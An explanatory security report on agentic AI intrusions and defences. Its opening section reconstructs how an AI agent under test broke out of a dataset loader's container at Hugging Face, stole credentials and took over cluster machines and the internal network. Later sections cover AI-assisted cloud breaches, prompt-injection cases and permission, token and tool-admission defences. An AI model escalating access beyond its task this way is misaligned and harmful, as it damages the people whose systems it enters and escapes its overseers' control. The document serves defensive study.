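Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) is a timeline of the attack, and Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reprints its summary. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agent's actions from 9 to 13 July, including its activity on an outside machine it used as a base. According to Akamai, a security and cloud company, the agent spent two and a half days inside Hugging Face's own systems.

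The agent began without any credential for Hugging Face's cluster or a network route to it, as Delinea's *Every credential was a read* points out. It could only supply a dataset, which Hugging Face's software would open and process. Two flaws in the software that loads datasets then let it in:

1. A data file caused the loader to return files from its own container, the isolated environment in which it ran. These included the loader's source code and the container's environment settings, which held secrets and tokens.
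2. A template in a dataset's configuration caused the loader to run the agent's code inside the container.

In the first of these, the loader was a confused deputy. It had permission to read its own files, and it read them for an outsider who lacked that permission. The second gave the agent a foothold.

Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) gives the times of the main steps on 11 July, a Saturday:

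| Time (UTC) | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 10:10 | Read the credential that the cluster had issued to the container, and began to explore the cluster's management interface |
| 15:51 | Obtained a token that could write, and began to use a dataset repository as a place to leave material |
| 17:33 | Used temporary cloud credentials from outside addresses to list networks, clusters and software stores |
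| 19:53 | Gained full control of machines in the cluster, eventually 11 of them |
| 19:59 | Opened an internal database with a fixed password from the container's environment |
| 20:23 | Read a single stored object that contained 136 production keys |
| 21:23 | Used a stolen network key to join a compromised machine to the company's internal network |
| 22:43 | Reached an internal connector whose shared credential amounted to administrator rights across the environment |

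The sequence took about twelve and a half hours. The step at 19:53 depended on an excessive permission similar to the support agent's. According to trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, the agent obtained 24-hour tokens belonging to the cluster's storage driver, the software that connects containers to their storage. The driver was allowed to create containers anywhere in the cluster. The agent used that permission to create a container with access to the files of the machine it ran on, and then used that access to take over the machine.

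Most of the remaining damage came through two of the 136 keys. One was a reusable key for Tailscale, the private network software that Hugging Face used. Компьютерное Обозрение's *Tailscale визнала обмеження zero trust після інциденту з Hugging Face* reports Tailscale's finding that the agent used this key over several days to connect 181 outside machines to Hugging Face's internal network, with the rights of its build systems. Tailscale found no flaw in its software and blamed a long-lived key that should not have existed. It also recommended its own products.

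The other was the connector's credential, which several clusters shared. With it, the agent became an administrator of two clusters within one second. The agent also took a key for signing login tokens and a token for Hugging Face's code on GitHub.

Delinea, which sells software for managing privileged accounts, divides the escalation into 12 steps. In ten, the agent read a credential, and in the other two it used something it had already read to issue itself a token. This closely matches the definition of reach, applied over several rounds in a real system. A list of the container's direct permissions would have shown little of the access the agent eventually gained. However, Delinea has a commercial interest in emphasizing credentials, and the agent could not have started without the two flaws in the loader.

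Administrator rights over the clusters could have exposed far more than the agent took. Hugging Face found that the agent accessed five datasets of customers' content, whose names and files suggested a connection to the test. The only customer records it read were operational data about searches. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) also reports no tampering with public models or datasets and says the company's published software was clean. The loss was small because of what the agent was looking for, and an extortionist with the same access would have had reason to take much more.

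Hugging Face's account is a reconstruction from logs, some of which it recovered from the agent's outside base. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* offers separate evidence from two public repositories where the agent stored its working files. Researchers retrieved 510 of the 544 items in them. The agent had uploaded the files between 17:01 on 11 July and 01:38 the next morning, which matches the hours of the escalation. The files cover less than a day, so they cannot confirm the rest of the timeline.

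SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that the intruder's techniques were old but its speed and independence were new. That seems right for the escalation, since a human intruder could have exploited the service credentials' excessive permissions just as well, though probably more slowly.

The incident may also affect how MITRE grades the Escape to Host technique, which its July 2026 ATLAS file lists as Demonstrated. The Hugging Face agent broke out of a container on a company's production system. The agent was part of a test but the company was not, so the incident is closer to Realized.

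### What AI shortened in Sygnia's case

Sygnia reported in July 2026 on a lone intruder who tried to extort money from a company that used AWS. The intrusion took 72 hours, whereas one person would normally need several weeks, according to ThaiCERT's *Lone Hacker Uses AI to Successfully Breach AWS Cloud Environment* (2026).

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target*, the intruder got an access key through weaknesses in an application that was open to the internet. With AI assistance, the intruder then worked on four tasks at once:

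- searching the AWS environment for more credentials;
- creating ways to return, such as new users and access keys, remote connections to machines, and altered deployment files;
- copying data out of databases;
- showing the victim what the intruder could do, for example by blocking access to buckets, shutting down services and deleting queued messages.

OODA Loop's *Lone Attacker Uses AI to Breach AWS Cloud Environment in 72 Hours* quotes Sygnia as saying that AI helped the intruder more quickly learn the victim's environment, build tools, and put together commands and adapt them to that environment. These jobs take up much of an intruder's time after the first login because every company's accounts are arranged differently. The intruder also saved time by working on four tasks in parallel, which is hard for one person to do without automation.

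The published details do not show that AI enabled the initial access, and the intruder exploited ordinary weaknesses. Sygnia found gaps in how the company managed secrets, identities, software deployment and cloud permissions, and the company was also poorly prepared to detect an intrusion. In a well-run account, the same intruder would have had fewer weaknesses to exploit quickly with AI.

Sygnia inferred the use of AI from what the intruder left behind. Elektrine's *Sygnia*, a summary of the findings, lists scripts, neatly structured reports and highly parallel activity, and reports that Sygnia saw no previously unknown flaws or new malware. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1586* accordingly describes the workflows as only "purportedly" AI-assisted. The time saved is uncertain because the 72 hours were measured, while the several weeks are an estimate of how long the intrusion would otherwise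 have taken.

Unit 42 describes a similar case in which the attacker claimed, during negotiations, to have used leading AI models and software that coordinates agents for attacks. After the attacker gained entry, the agents mapped the victim's systems, searched its source code, seized credentials with full control, started unauthorised software builds and obtained master keys to its cloud AI services. This took less than ten hours, and Unit 42 estimates that human teams would need roughly two weeks. The claim about AI needs some caution because an extortionist benefits from seeming formidable, but the pace of the intrusion supports it.

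These times are not directly comparable with each other or with the eight minutes in the Sysdig case, because Sygnia's 72 hours include time spent on theft and sabotage after the intruder had wide access.

### Which stages attackers use AI for

Incident reports favour the fastest and most unusual attacks, so they give a poor picture of what most attackers do with AI. Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), covers a larger group. It summarised what each user had done with Claude over the year and matched it to ATT&CK techniques, which gave 13,873 observations.

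Most of the activity was preparation. Of the 832 users, 574 (69 per cent) used the model to develop tools such as malware, and 84.4 per cent used it for at least one method of avoiding detection. Only 54 users (6.5 per cent) used it for lateral movement inside a victim's network. Privilege escalation made up 2.4 per cent of all observations and lateral movement 0.7 per cent.

Guru and colleagues compared the first six months with the second and found a small shift towards work inside victims' systems. Account discovery (finding out which accounts exist in a system) increased by 8.9 per cent and automated data theft by 6.2 per cent. Tool development fell by 12 per cent and phishing by 8.6 per cent. They also write that the concentration on early stages remained stable over the year. Both findings can be true if most users still sought help with preparation at the end of the year and a few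 more sought help with later stages.

The increase in risk was larger. Anthropic gave each user a risk score that combines the attacker's profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential harm. The share of users with a medium or higher score rose from 33.5 per cent in the first half to 56.1 per cent in the second. Users who asked for help with lateral movement scored 56.4 on average, against 46.8 for the whole group. Part of that gap may arise because the scoring method gives lateral movement one of the highest weights.

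A few users went beyond asking for advice and had the model carry out attacks. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic stopped in November 2025, the attackers connected standard hacking tools to Claude Code through MCP, and the model ran the tools and decided what to do next. The campaign received the maximum score of 100, although it used only 30 techniques and several low-risk users used more.

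The sample limits what these figures can show. Anthropic chose the 832 accounts from a larger set of banned accounts because it had enough detail about them to identify the techniques. The sample leaves out attackers Anthropic failed to notice and those who used other companies' models. It also leaves out attackers who run unrestricted models on their own machines, who may be the most likely to use AI inside a victim's network. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise in risk scores.

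The study is weakest on the kind of escalation described here. Attacks on cloud infrastructure and escapes from containers were rare in its data, although both are common in real intrusions. Attackers may need little help from AI with these techniques, or may have used tools that Anthropic could not see. The study also ended in March 2026, four months before the intrusion at Hugging Face.

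## Limiting what an agent's identity can do

Most of the intruders in the previous section gained privileged access by using permissions that the victim had already granted to some program. A company can't prevent every leaked key or hostile ticket, but it decides which identity each agent uses and what that identity may do, which determines how much an attacker gains by taking over the agent.

### Whose identity an agent uses

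An agent can sign in with a service account shared with other programs, with its own identity, or with permissions delegated by the person it works for.

A shared service account is the easiest identity to give an agent, because the company usually has one already. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual faults of such accounts: developers create long-lived credentials, embed them in configuration, give them standing permissions and never review them. Agents make this worse, because they choose their actions from inputs the developer never saw and can pass work to other agents. Suppose a firm's support agent, billing script and backup job all use one account. The account then needs the permissions of all three, the logs show the same name for each, and the firm cannot disable the agent's access without stopping the backups.

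A firm that gives an agent its own identity can grant it only the permissions it needs and disable it separately. But anyone who can instruct the agent can use its permissions. An employee who is not allowed to open salary records could get them by asking a personnel agent that has access, which makes the agent a confused deputy.

If the agent acts with the user's delegated permissions, the same request fails because the employee has no access to the salary records. But an administrator's agent may then have an administrator's powers. The logs may also show only the user's name, so an investigator can't tell the person's actions from the agent's. OAuth's token exchange, in which a program swaps one token for another, can help with the logs. According to *Bounded Agents* (2026), the new token can record the chain of parties acting on the user's behalf.

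*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes agent identities that exist only for one task or session. They make the logs more precise and leave an attacker less to reuse, but the company needs software that creates and removes them automatically.

The support agent has no obvious user, because its requests come from strangers with no account at the firm. The firm therefore has to give the agent its own identity and name an employee responsible for it.

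### Three mitigations and their costs

Three mitigations in ATLAS deal directly with agents' permissions. MITRE describes what each one requires but not its drawbacks, so those in the last column are inferred from how each measure works.

| Mitigation | Where it applies | What it requires | Main cost in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged AI Agent Permissions Configuration (AML.M0026) | Agents with more privileges than a normal user, or with several users | Access rules based on roles or attributes, and only the permissions the task needs | Somebody must work out what each task needs and keep the rules current; unforeseen requests fail |
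| Single-User AI Agent Permissions Configuration (AML.M0027) | Agents that represent one user | Delegated access from the user's account, no permission that the user lacks, and removal of the agent when its role ends | The agent cannot do jobs that need more than one person's access, and may stop working when that person leaves |
| AI Agent Tools Permissions Configuration (AML.M0028) | Tools that several agents share | The tool takes on the identity, permissions and restrictions of the agent that calls it | The tool must distinguish its callers and cannot use one powerful credential for all of them; older tools may need rewriting |

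M0026 fits the support agent, which serves many people. Under a role-based rule, every agent that answers tickets would get the same permissions. An attribute-based rule can also depend on facts about the request, such as which customer opened the ticket, so the agent could read only that customer's records. This gives better protection, but it works only if the firm has labelled its records correctly.

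M0027 is only as strict as the user's own permissions. If the firm lets every employee read all 12 storage buckets, an agent that inherits an employee's permissions can read all 12 too.

M0028 addresses a problem that the other two don't. If the firm carefully limits the support agent but connects it to a database tool that uses an administrator's password for every caller, the agent can get anything the tool will fetch, whatever its own permissions are. Composio's shared connections, described earlier, have the same weakness.

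### The intersection of user, agent and task

*Overlaying Governance* (2026) argues that an authorization system should check every action against both the agent's own identity and the authority delegated to it at that moment. That authority depends on the user and on the task, which gives a simple rule:

E = U ∩ A ∩ T

U is the set of actions the user may take, A is the set the agent's identity may take, T is the set the task requires, and E is the set the agent may actually take. An action must be in U, A and T to be in E.

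Set U stops employees from using an agent to get around their own restrictions. Set A stops an administrator's agent from having all of the administrator's powers, and set T stops an agent from using a permission it needs only for some other job.

Cloud platforms already support part of this. On AWS, a program that requests temporary credentials for a role can attach a session policy, and the credentials then permit only what both the role and that policy allow, which is the intersection of A and T. To include U, the company's own software has to look up the user's permissions and write them into the session policy.

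The rule should also hold when one agent passes work to another. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that an agent pass on only those of its permissions that the smaller task requires. This would have stopped the attack in which a hostile ticket led the support agent to ask the coding agent for build settings. The support agent is not allowed to read those settings, so the coding agent could not have read them on the support agent's behalf, even though it can read them for its own work.

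*Bounded Agents* notes that standard OAuth token exchange records who acted for whom but does not itself narrow the permissions at each step. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes proposed cryptographic credentials that an agent can pass on with less authority but never with more. It also describes SAGA, a system that separates permission to contact an agent from permission for each later request. Under such a system, the support agent could still file bug reports, but the coding agent would not have to follow every instruction in them.

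### Who decides what a task needs

T is the hardest of the three sets to define. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) warns that an estimate of the authority a task needs can be too narrow or too broad. If a model makes the estimate after reading the request, an attacker who writes the request can also influence the estimate. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) raises this concern about PAuth, a system that derives permissions from a task's description in ordinary language, because a manipulated prompt may ask for more than the user intended.

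CapScope, a system described in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), uses trusted input to set an upper limit for the whole task. It stores each agent's permissions outside the text the model reads, so injected instructions can't edit them, and it checks every tool call against them. A support ticket is not trusted input, so the invented firm should define T once, for the general job of answering a ticket, and apply the same limits whatever a particular ticket asks for.

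A list of buckets is also too coarse to describe a task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* distinguishes five levels at which a company can restrict an agent, and each has an equivalent for the support agent:

| Level | Possible limit for the support agent |
|---|---|
| Tools the agent can see | Help search, ticket reader and reply tool, but no vault tool |
| Whether the current step needs the tool | No reply before the agent has opened a ticket |
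| Details of the call | Replies go only to the address that opened the ticket |
| Data returned to the model | Software removes passwords and card numbers first |
| Delegation to other agents | Bug reports carry no permission to read build settings |

Stricter checks will sometimes refuse legitimate work. If the checks wrongly block one call in 100 and each ticket takes five calls, about 49 of every 1,000 tickets will hit at least one refusal (1 − 0.99^5, if the errors are independent). Staff who handle those tickets will be tempted to give the agent general read permission again. For this reason, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring false refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as the number of attacks a system prevents.

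### From 82 resources to one

Suppose the invented firm makes its support manager responsible for the agent. She has permission to read three buckets and no secrets, but answering a ticket requires only the one that holds help articles.

| Set | Buckets | Secrets |
|---|---|---|
| U: the support manager | 3 | 0 |
| A: the agent's existing role | 12 | 30 |
| T: answering a ticket | 1 | 0 |
| E: allowed by all three | 1 | 0 |

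The earlier calculation of reach started with 42 resources and added 40 more through the four cloud keys in the vault. The calculation now starts with one bucket. If the bucket contains no credentials, the first round adds nothing, and the reach stays at one resource.

The firm should still narrow the agent's role. U and T apply only to requests that pass through the software that enforces them. If a thief takes the agent's sign-in secret and uses it elsewhere, only A applies, so the old role would still let the thief reach all 82 resources. If the role permitted only the one bucket, the firm would have to replace one credential instead of 31 after the developer published the agent's secret on GitHub.

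An intruder who controls the agent after these changes can still do some damage:

- read everything in the help bucket, which matters if anyone has stored unpublished articles there;
- read mail and tickets through the agent's other tools, including any passwords that customers have pasted into them;
- write to customers in the firm's name, for example to ask them for payment details;
- send misleading bug reports to the coding agent, if the firm allows the support agent to file them.

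The count covers only the agent's cloud role, so it includes none of these. Limiting the details of each call would reduce the second and third, because the agent could then read only the ticket it is handling and reply only to the person who sent it.

The reach can also grow again without any change to the agent's permissions. If a developer saves one of the four cloud keys in the help bucket, the reach rises from one to 11.

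### Credentials issued when a program needs them

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out the zero trust approach in its publication SP 800-207. Under zero trust, a system decides on each request for access and doesn't trust a sender merely for being inside the company's network. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that SP 800-207 refers to users and devices, and an agent is neither. The paper proposes giving an agent its own short-lived identity and a separate delegation that limits what it may do on someone else's behalf.

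For the identity, it recommends the model used by SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying software. The program proves what it is to an identity authority, which gives it a signed document containing its name. The document is valid for minutes and the system replaces it automatically, so developers have no permanent password to copy into a settings file. Azure's managed identities and AWS's roles, described at the start, offer a similar benefit on their own platforms.

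The delegation would be a token naming the person the agent acts for, the task, the permitted tools, actions and network destinations, a budget and an expiry time. The support agent's token might name the support manager and one ticket, permit only the help search and the reply tool, and expire after 15 minutes. An attacker who stole it could interfere with that ticket but could not open the vault.

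### Tokens that work for only one holder

Most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, so anyone who has a copy of one can use it. A holder-bound token also requires a private key, which the rightful holder uses to sign each request. The service checks the signature against the public key recorded for the token. A copy of the token in a log or a public file is useless without the private key.

The protection depends on where the key is stored. If a program saves the token and the key in the same folder, a thief who copies the folder gets both. A security chip that signs requests without releasing the key prevents this, but an intruder who can run code on the machine can still use the chip to sign requests.

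In the Drift theft, the intruder used the stolen tokens from rented servers. Holder-bound tokens would have failed there without the matching key. However, the intruder had been inside Drift's AWS environment and might have copied the keys too, unless Drift had stored them in hardware.

Binding a token to its holder does not protect against prompt injection, because an agent that follows malicious instructions in a ticket makes the request itself, from its usual machine and with its own key.

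### When a short lifetime helps

If the support agent uses tokens that last one hour and a developer accidentally publishes one on GitHub, an attacker who finds it 30 days later can't use it because it has expired. A client secret left in the same place might still work after 30 days.

Suppose an attacker steals a running agent's token 40 minutes before it expires. In the GitHub case that Microsoft described, the attacker's agent, which probably ran on ARTEX, took five minutes to get from its first search to the key vault. Forty minutes is eight times as long, and the real margin is greater because those five minutes included finding the secret, which an attacker who already has the token doesn't need to do.

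If a thief takes a token at a random moment in its lifetime of L minutes, the chance that at least t minutes remain is 1 − t/L, or zero if t is longer than L. The next table applies this formula to three attack times from earlier sections.

| Token lifetime | At least 5 minutes left (GitHub search to vault) | At least 8 minutes left (Sysdig case) | At least 3 hours left (FBI alert) |
|---|---|---|---|
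| 24 hours | 99.7% | 99.4% | 87.5% |
| 1 hour | 92% | 87% | 0% |
| 15 minutes | 67% | 47% | 0% |
| 5 minutes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The three times started at different points in the attacks, so the columns are only a rough guide. Even so, cutting the lifetime from 24 hours to one hour stops an intruder who needs three hours but rarely one who needs five minutes.

The table also applies only if the thief cannot get another token, but an intruder who controls the agent's machine can. An intruder with permission to create accounts or secrets needs the first token only long enough to create a lasting credential, as attackers did in the Sysdig and ConnectWise cases.

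A short lifetime therefore helps when an attacker uses a copied credential some time after it leaks, for example after finding it in an old commit, log or backup, or buying it. When an attacker uses the token at once, controls the machine that renews it, or misleads the agent into acting, only the scope of the permission limits the damage. With the narrowed role, an attacker whose stolen token is valid for another 40 minutes can only read one bucket.

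When tokens expire quickly, programs must request new ones more often, and if the service that issues them fails, every agent that depends on it soon stops working.

### Brokers that keep the secret from the agent

A broker is a program that holds credentials and uses them on an agent's behalf. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes one for MCP servers. After the user logs in, the gateway stores the OAuth token and gives the client a session handle, a reference that doesn't work with other services. The client sends the handle with each call, and the gateway looks up the matching token, renews it if necessary, and forwards the request.

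*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a stricter arrangement, in which the broker checks that the user has permitted an operation and then carries it out itself. The agent never receives a credential it could reuse.

In the ticket attack, the support agent put a cloud key into its reply to the attacker. With a strict broker, the agent could have requested a help article but not the key. Hiding credentials from the agent also protects them from accidental logging and from malicious tools that read the agent's settings.

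The agent can still request a harmful action through the broker, which will carry it out if the agent's permissions allow it. A thief who steals a session handle can also send requests through the gateway. Because the gateway renews expired tokens without asking the user, the thief's access can last as long as the session, even if each token lasts only a few minutes.

A broker also gathers many credentials in one place. An intruder at Composio, which is a broker, got into the systems that handled thousands of customers' connections. Model gateways attracted attackers for the same reason, since one server held keys for several providers. A broker makes sense only if the company can protect it better than it could protect the separate agents, and if each request runs with the caller's permissions.

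### MCP's current authorization rules

The protocol's current rules date from 28 July 2026 and apply to servers that clients contact over the web. Authorization is optional, as explained earlier. Where a server uses it, Model Context Protocol requires tokens that work for one server only:

1. The client learns from the MCP server which authorization server issues its tokens.
2. It asks that authorization server for a token and states the address of the MCP server it wants to use.
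3. The authorization server records the intended recipient with the token.
4. The MCP server checks the recipient on every request and rejects any token issued for another service.

Suppose the coding agent connects to the firm's code server and to a malicious server presented as a weather forecast service. The malicious server receives a token with every request from the agent. If it sends that token to the code server, the code server rejects it.

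The ban on forwarding tokens, mentioned earlier, protects the services behind an MCP server. Without it, a cloud service that the server calls would have to accept tokens meant for other systems, so a token stolen from one of those systems would also work on the cloud service.

Krakauer and Schaad rate controls by whether a developer can prove with a test that they work and whether an attacker can get around them without exploiting a bug. Checking an OAuth token meets both criteria, so they give it their highest confidence rating. Filtering hostile text out of a tool's results fails, because there are endless ways to phrase an instruction.

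The rules don't fully protect against stolen tokens. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), clients must always name the MCP server, but binding a token to that server works only if the authorization server supports it. The document recommends short-lived access tokens but doesn't require them. MCP clients also send their tokens as bearer tokens, so a thief who copies the code server's token from a laptop can use it on the code server until it expires.

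The scopes a client requests also depend on the server, which should specify the permissions needed for the current request. If it doesn't, the client asks for every permission in the server's published list. Under the specification, that list is meant to cover only basic functions, but a developer who lists everything will cause clients to request more access than they need.

### How many servers follow the rules

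Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, used search engines that index internet-connected systems to find 7,973 live remote servers. They sorted the servers by how each one checks who is connecting.

| Method | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

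At most about 30 per cent of these servers could therefore follow the OAuth rules. Some had little time to adopt them. The first version of the protocol, in November 2024, had no login requirement for remote servers. The March 2025 version introduced OAuth, and the check on a token's intended recipient became mandatory only in June 2025.

Zhou and colleagues looked at a random selection of open servers that required no login. Most were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data, but one was a company's internal customer database, which let anyone who connected query more than 5,000 records with names, addresses and phone numbers.

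The researchers then tested 119 of the OAuth servers in detail and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. The most common type of flaw, present in 96.6 per cent of the servers, involved automatic registration, which lets a new client register itself with the authorization server. Weak checks during registration can let an attacker register a client and trick a user into approving it. The July 2026 rules discourage automatic registration and keep it only for compatibility with older systems.

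This result can't be generalized to all OAuth servers. The test covered only servers that offered automatic registration, which is where most of the flaws were, and fewer than half of the OAuth servers advertised it. It also left out 316 servers because strict company access controls blocked the researchers, and those servers may well be better protected.

The study also doesn't show how many servers check a token's intended recipient or refuse to pass tokens on, because neither failure is among its nine flaw types. There is some evidence that developers make both mistakes. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) includes faults in which a token's recipient did not match or a server forwarded tokens without verifying them. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software and so has a commercial interest in the claim, writes that developers still commonly leave the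 server's address out of token requests and don't check the recipient.

A smaller study suggests that hosting companies influence whether a server requires a login. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, reached 76 servers from two public directories. Of the 56 on the hosting platform Smithery, 53 required a login, none was open, and three failed to connect. Of the 20 hosted elsewhere, ten required a login and seven were open. Smithery puts its own login in front of every server, so its customers don't have to build one. Sohail acknowledges that developers who choose Smithery may also care more about security. The measurements date from June 2025.

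Sohail found that requiring a login also keeps outsiders from inspecting a server's tools, so a scanner that looks for poisoned tool descriptions could check only the seven open servers. A company that wants to vet a protected server must first get credentials for it.

### Extending the rules

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project announced that its Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension, which lets an organisation centrally manage its staff's access to MCP servers, is stable. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that the organisation's identity provider, the system that handles staff logins, controls who may use which server. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* describes support for the extension in Claude, where administrators can set up connections for the whole organisation. Central control can prevent broad grants like the one in the Vercel breach, but only for connections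 that go through it and only if administrators choose narrow permissions.

The MCP specification has few rules on how a server should act for a user in another service. Developers must work out for themselves how to carry over the user's identity, according to *OAuth in MCP* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co. In May 2026 a request to add a standard method was still open. Without a standard method, a developer may give the server a single powerful account for all users, which M0028 is meant to prevent.

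*SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a larger change to the protocol. Every person, agent, tool and server would have an entry in a shared registry, and both sides of a connection would prove their identities. Each call would include who delegated it and how risky it is, and the system would check this information against a policy and log it. The paper illustrates the design with examples. The design would make stolen credentials and false identities less useful, but a registered agent that obeys a hostile ticket would still have a valid identity. The registry would also need an operator that competing companies trust.

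There is little research on this subject compared with research on attacks. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of security research on coding agents, lists only two papers on identity and delegated credentials. One extends OAuth and the login standard OpenID Connect so that companies can add agents without replacing their existing systems. The other shows formally that a single agent with an unverifiable identity undermines checks on every agent after it in the chain. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) found that existing defences for MCP concentrate on tools, with persistent gaps in the host application, the network connection and the supply chain.

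### Evidence that the limits work

The studies above measured flaws and designs rather than intrusions. Zhou and colleagues counted weaknesses in servers, but did not compare how often attackers broke into servers with and without them. Krakauer and Schaad tried their controls on one company's file-transfer server. The controls they had rated highly worked and those they had rated poorly failed, but a test on one server is weak evidence of how often narrower permissions stop real attackers.

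Tests of agents' permission systems are also hard to compare. AgenTRIM, which limits the tools available to an agent at each step, has the same purpose as several of the systems above, and its developers tested it with simulated attacks. But *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that researchers have not agreed on how to evaluate these systems, so one may block more attacks simply because it refuses more work.

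Incident reports provide indirect evidence. In both the Sysdig case and the five-minute theft, the attack depended on a particular permission, so narrowing that permission would have closed the attacker's route. The attackers might still have found another way.

The reports are also a biased sample, because companies often have to explain breaches in public but may never notice an intruder whom narrow permissions confined to a single storage bucket.

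## Controlling tools, watching their use and revoking access

Narrow permissions limit what an attacker gains by taking over an agent, but they would not have stopped the Postmark package from copying users' emails. A company also has to control which tools its agents load and what those agents do. If these controls fail, the company has to notice quickly and cut off access.

### Deciding which tools may run

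Under admission control, the host application checks each tool before an agent can use it and refuses any tool that fails. A company can combine four checks:

- An approved list names the servers and tools that the agent may use.
- A pinned version fixes one exact release, so the installer ignores later ones.
- A signed definition lets the host detect any change to a tool's name, description or inputs since a reviewer approved them.
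- A comparison at run time confirms that the tool now running matches the approved copy.

The table shows which layers of tool poisoning each check catches if an attacker alters a harmless tool after the company approves it.

| Check | Altered description | Altered code | Altered response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved list | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught |
| Pinned version of a local tool | Caught | Caught | Caught only if new code produces it |
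| Signed definition | Caught | Not caught | Not caught |
| Comparison at run time | Caught | Caught if the host can inspect the code | Not caught |

The approved list is still useful because it keeps out tools that nobody has reviewed. Pinning would have kept Postmark users on the last harmless version. Pinning does less for a remote server, because the host receives only definitions and results.

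None of these checks helps if the tool was harmful from the start. Rostamzadeh and colleagues describe a tool that passes review and misbehaves only later, at a certain time or in a certain state. If the trigger was in the code all along, the code never changes and the comparison finds no difference. Krakauer and Schaad make a similar point about checksums, which show whether a file has changed. If an attacker compromised a package before the developer recorded its checksum, the package will pass.

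### Attested tool-server admission

Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, proposes adding checks to MCP without changing the protocol's messages. His company, Enclawed, already ships the system in its agent gateway. Each server publishes a short signed document, and the host works through these steps:

1. The host downloads the document from a fixed address on the server. It gives the server's identity, publisher and version, and the sensitivity of the data it may handle.
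2. The host confirms that the document describes an MCP server and has a signature.
3. It looks up the signer's key in a list that the operator set in advance. The key must not have expired, and the operator must have authorised it to vouch for that level of sensitivity.
4. It verifies the signature, which fails if anyone has edited the document since signing.
5. It checks that the level is high enough for the data involved. If the document lists permitted addresses, the server must be at one of them.
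6. Before each tool call, it repeats these checks and looks for the tool's exact name on the operator's list for that server. It refuses any other tool before sending the call.
7. It records the decision in a log that reveals later tampering.

In strict mode a failed check blocks the connection, and in the more permissive mode it only produces a warning.

Metere built the system so that Enclawed's agent could use Google's mail server without being able to delete a mailbox. Google and other public servers don't publish the signed document yet, so for Google the gateway skips checking it and relies on Enclawed's own signed description of the connection. The list of permitted tools then provides most of the protection.

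Metere used a language model to try to get past both the tool list and the signature check. The model produced 27,025 different altered tool names and 14,378 forged documents, and the host refused them all. This is unsurprising, because the host accepts only exact names and valid signatures, and the model had no signing key. The tests did expose a weakness in how an earlier version of the software tied a document to a server's address.

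No test involved a harmful server that the operator had approved. The signed document does not cover the server's tool descriptions or code, and the list compares only tool names, so an approved server could alter any of the three layers and still pass. Metere leaves this to a separate monitor that records each tool's definition when the agent first uses it and checks for later changes. This monitor would catch an altered description, but not altered code behind an unchanged description.

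### Restricting an agent while it works

MITRE lists several ATLAS mitigations for a running agent, but the entries describe the measures without reporting tests of them.

Segmentation (AML.M0032) puts boundaries around an agent's tools and data, for example by running the tools in containers with limited network access and limiting how often the agent may call them. MITRE also recommends building each container from a clean image before every run, which removes anything an earlier attack left in it. Clean containers would not have been enough at Cline, because its jobs shared a cache outside them.

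Outbound limits let a program connect only to the addresses it needs. They would probably have blocked the malicious LiteLLM versions, which sent stolen keys to an unfamiliar web address. An attacker can sometimes get around these limits by sending data through a permitted address. The Johns Hopkins researchers got GitHub's agent to send out credentials in an ordinary code upload, and EchoLeak used an approved Microsoft Teams address.

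Another mitigation (AML.M0030) withholds tools, or requires a user to confirm their use, once untrusted data enters the model's context. The invented firm's support agent starts every job by reading a stranger's ticket, so this rule would always leave it with little more than help search and a reply tool. The firm's coding agent is harder to restrict. It could install packages before opening a bug report, but it would still need the command line afterwards to test a fix. MITRE suggests matching the restriction to the possible consequences.

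Input and output validation (AML.M0033) uses software outside the agent to check what enters and leaves each tool. If the firm's currency converter may return only a number and a currency code, the software will reject a fake error message that asks for a cloud key. For tools with such fixed formats, validation catches altered responses, which most of the admission checks miss. It does much less for tickets and web pages, where any wording may be legitimate.

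Krakauer and Schaad tried to protect free text on a company's file-transfer server by wrapping outside content in markers that showed where it came from. This failed because MCP cannot carry or enforce such markers. The company also decided against hiding sensitive fields from the model because users needed them.

### Asking a person first

MITRE's mitigation for human approval (AML.M0029) calls for a person to approve an agent's actions in advance, with several approvers for serious actions and little oversight of minor, repetitive ones. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most of 15 agent systems ask for approval of every command or call, whether serious or minor. Devin, a coding agent, instead asks the user to approve a plan.

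According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, frequent prompts lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes. Most of the prompts probably concern safe commands, so a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness.

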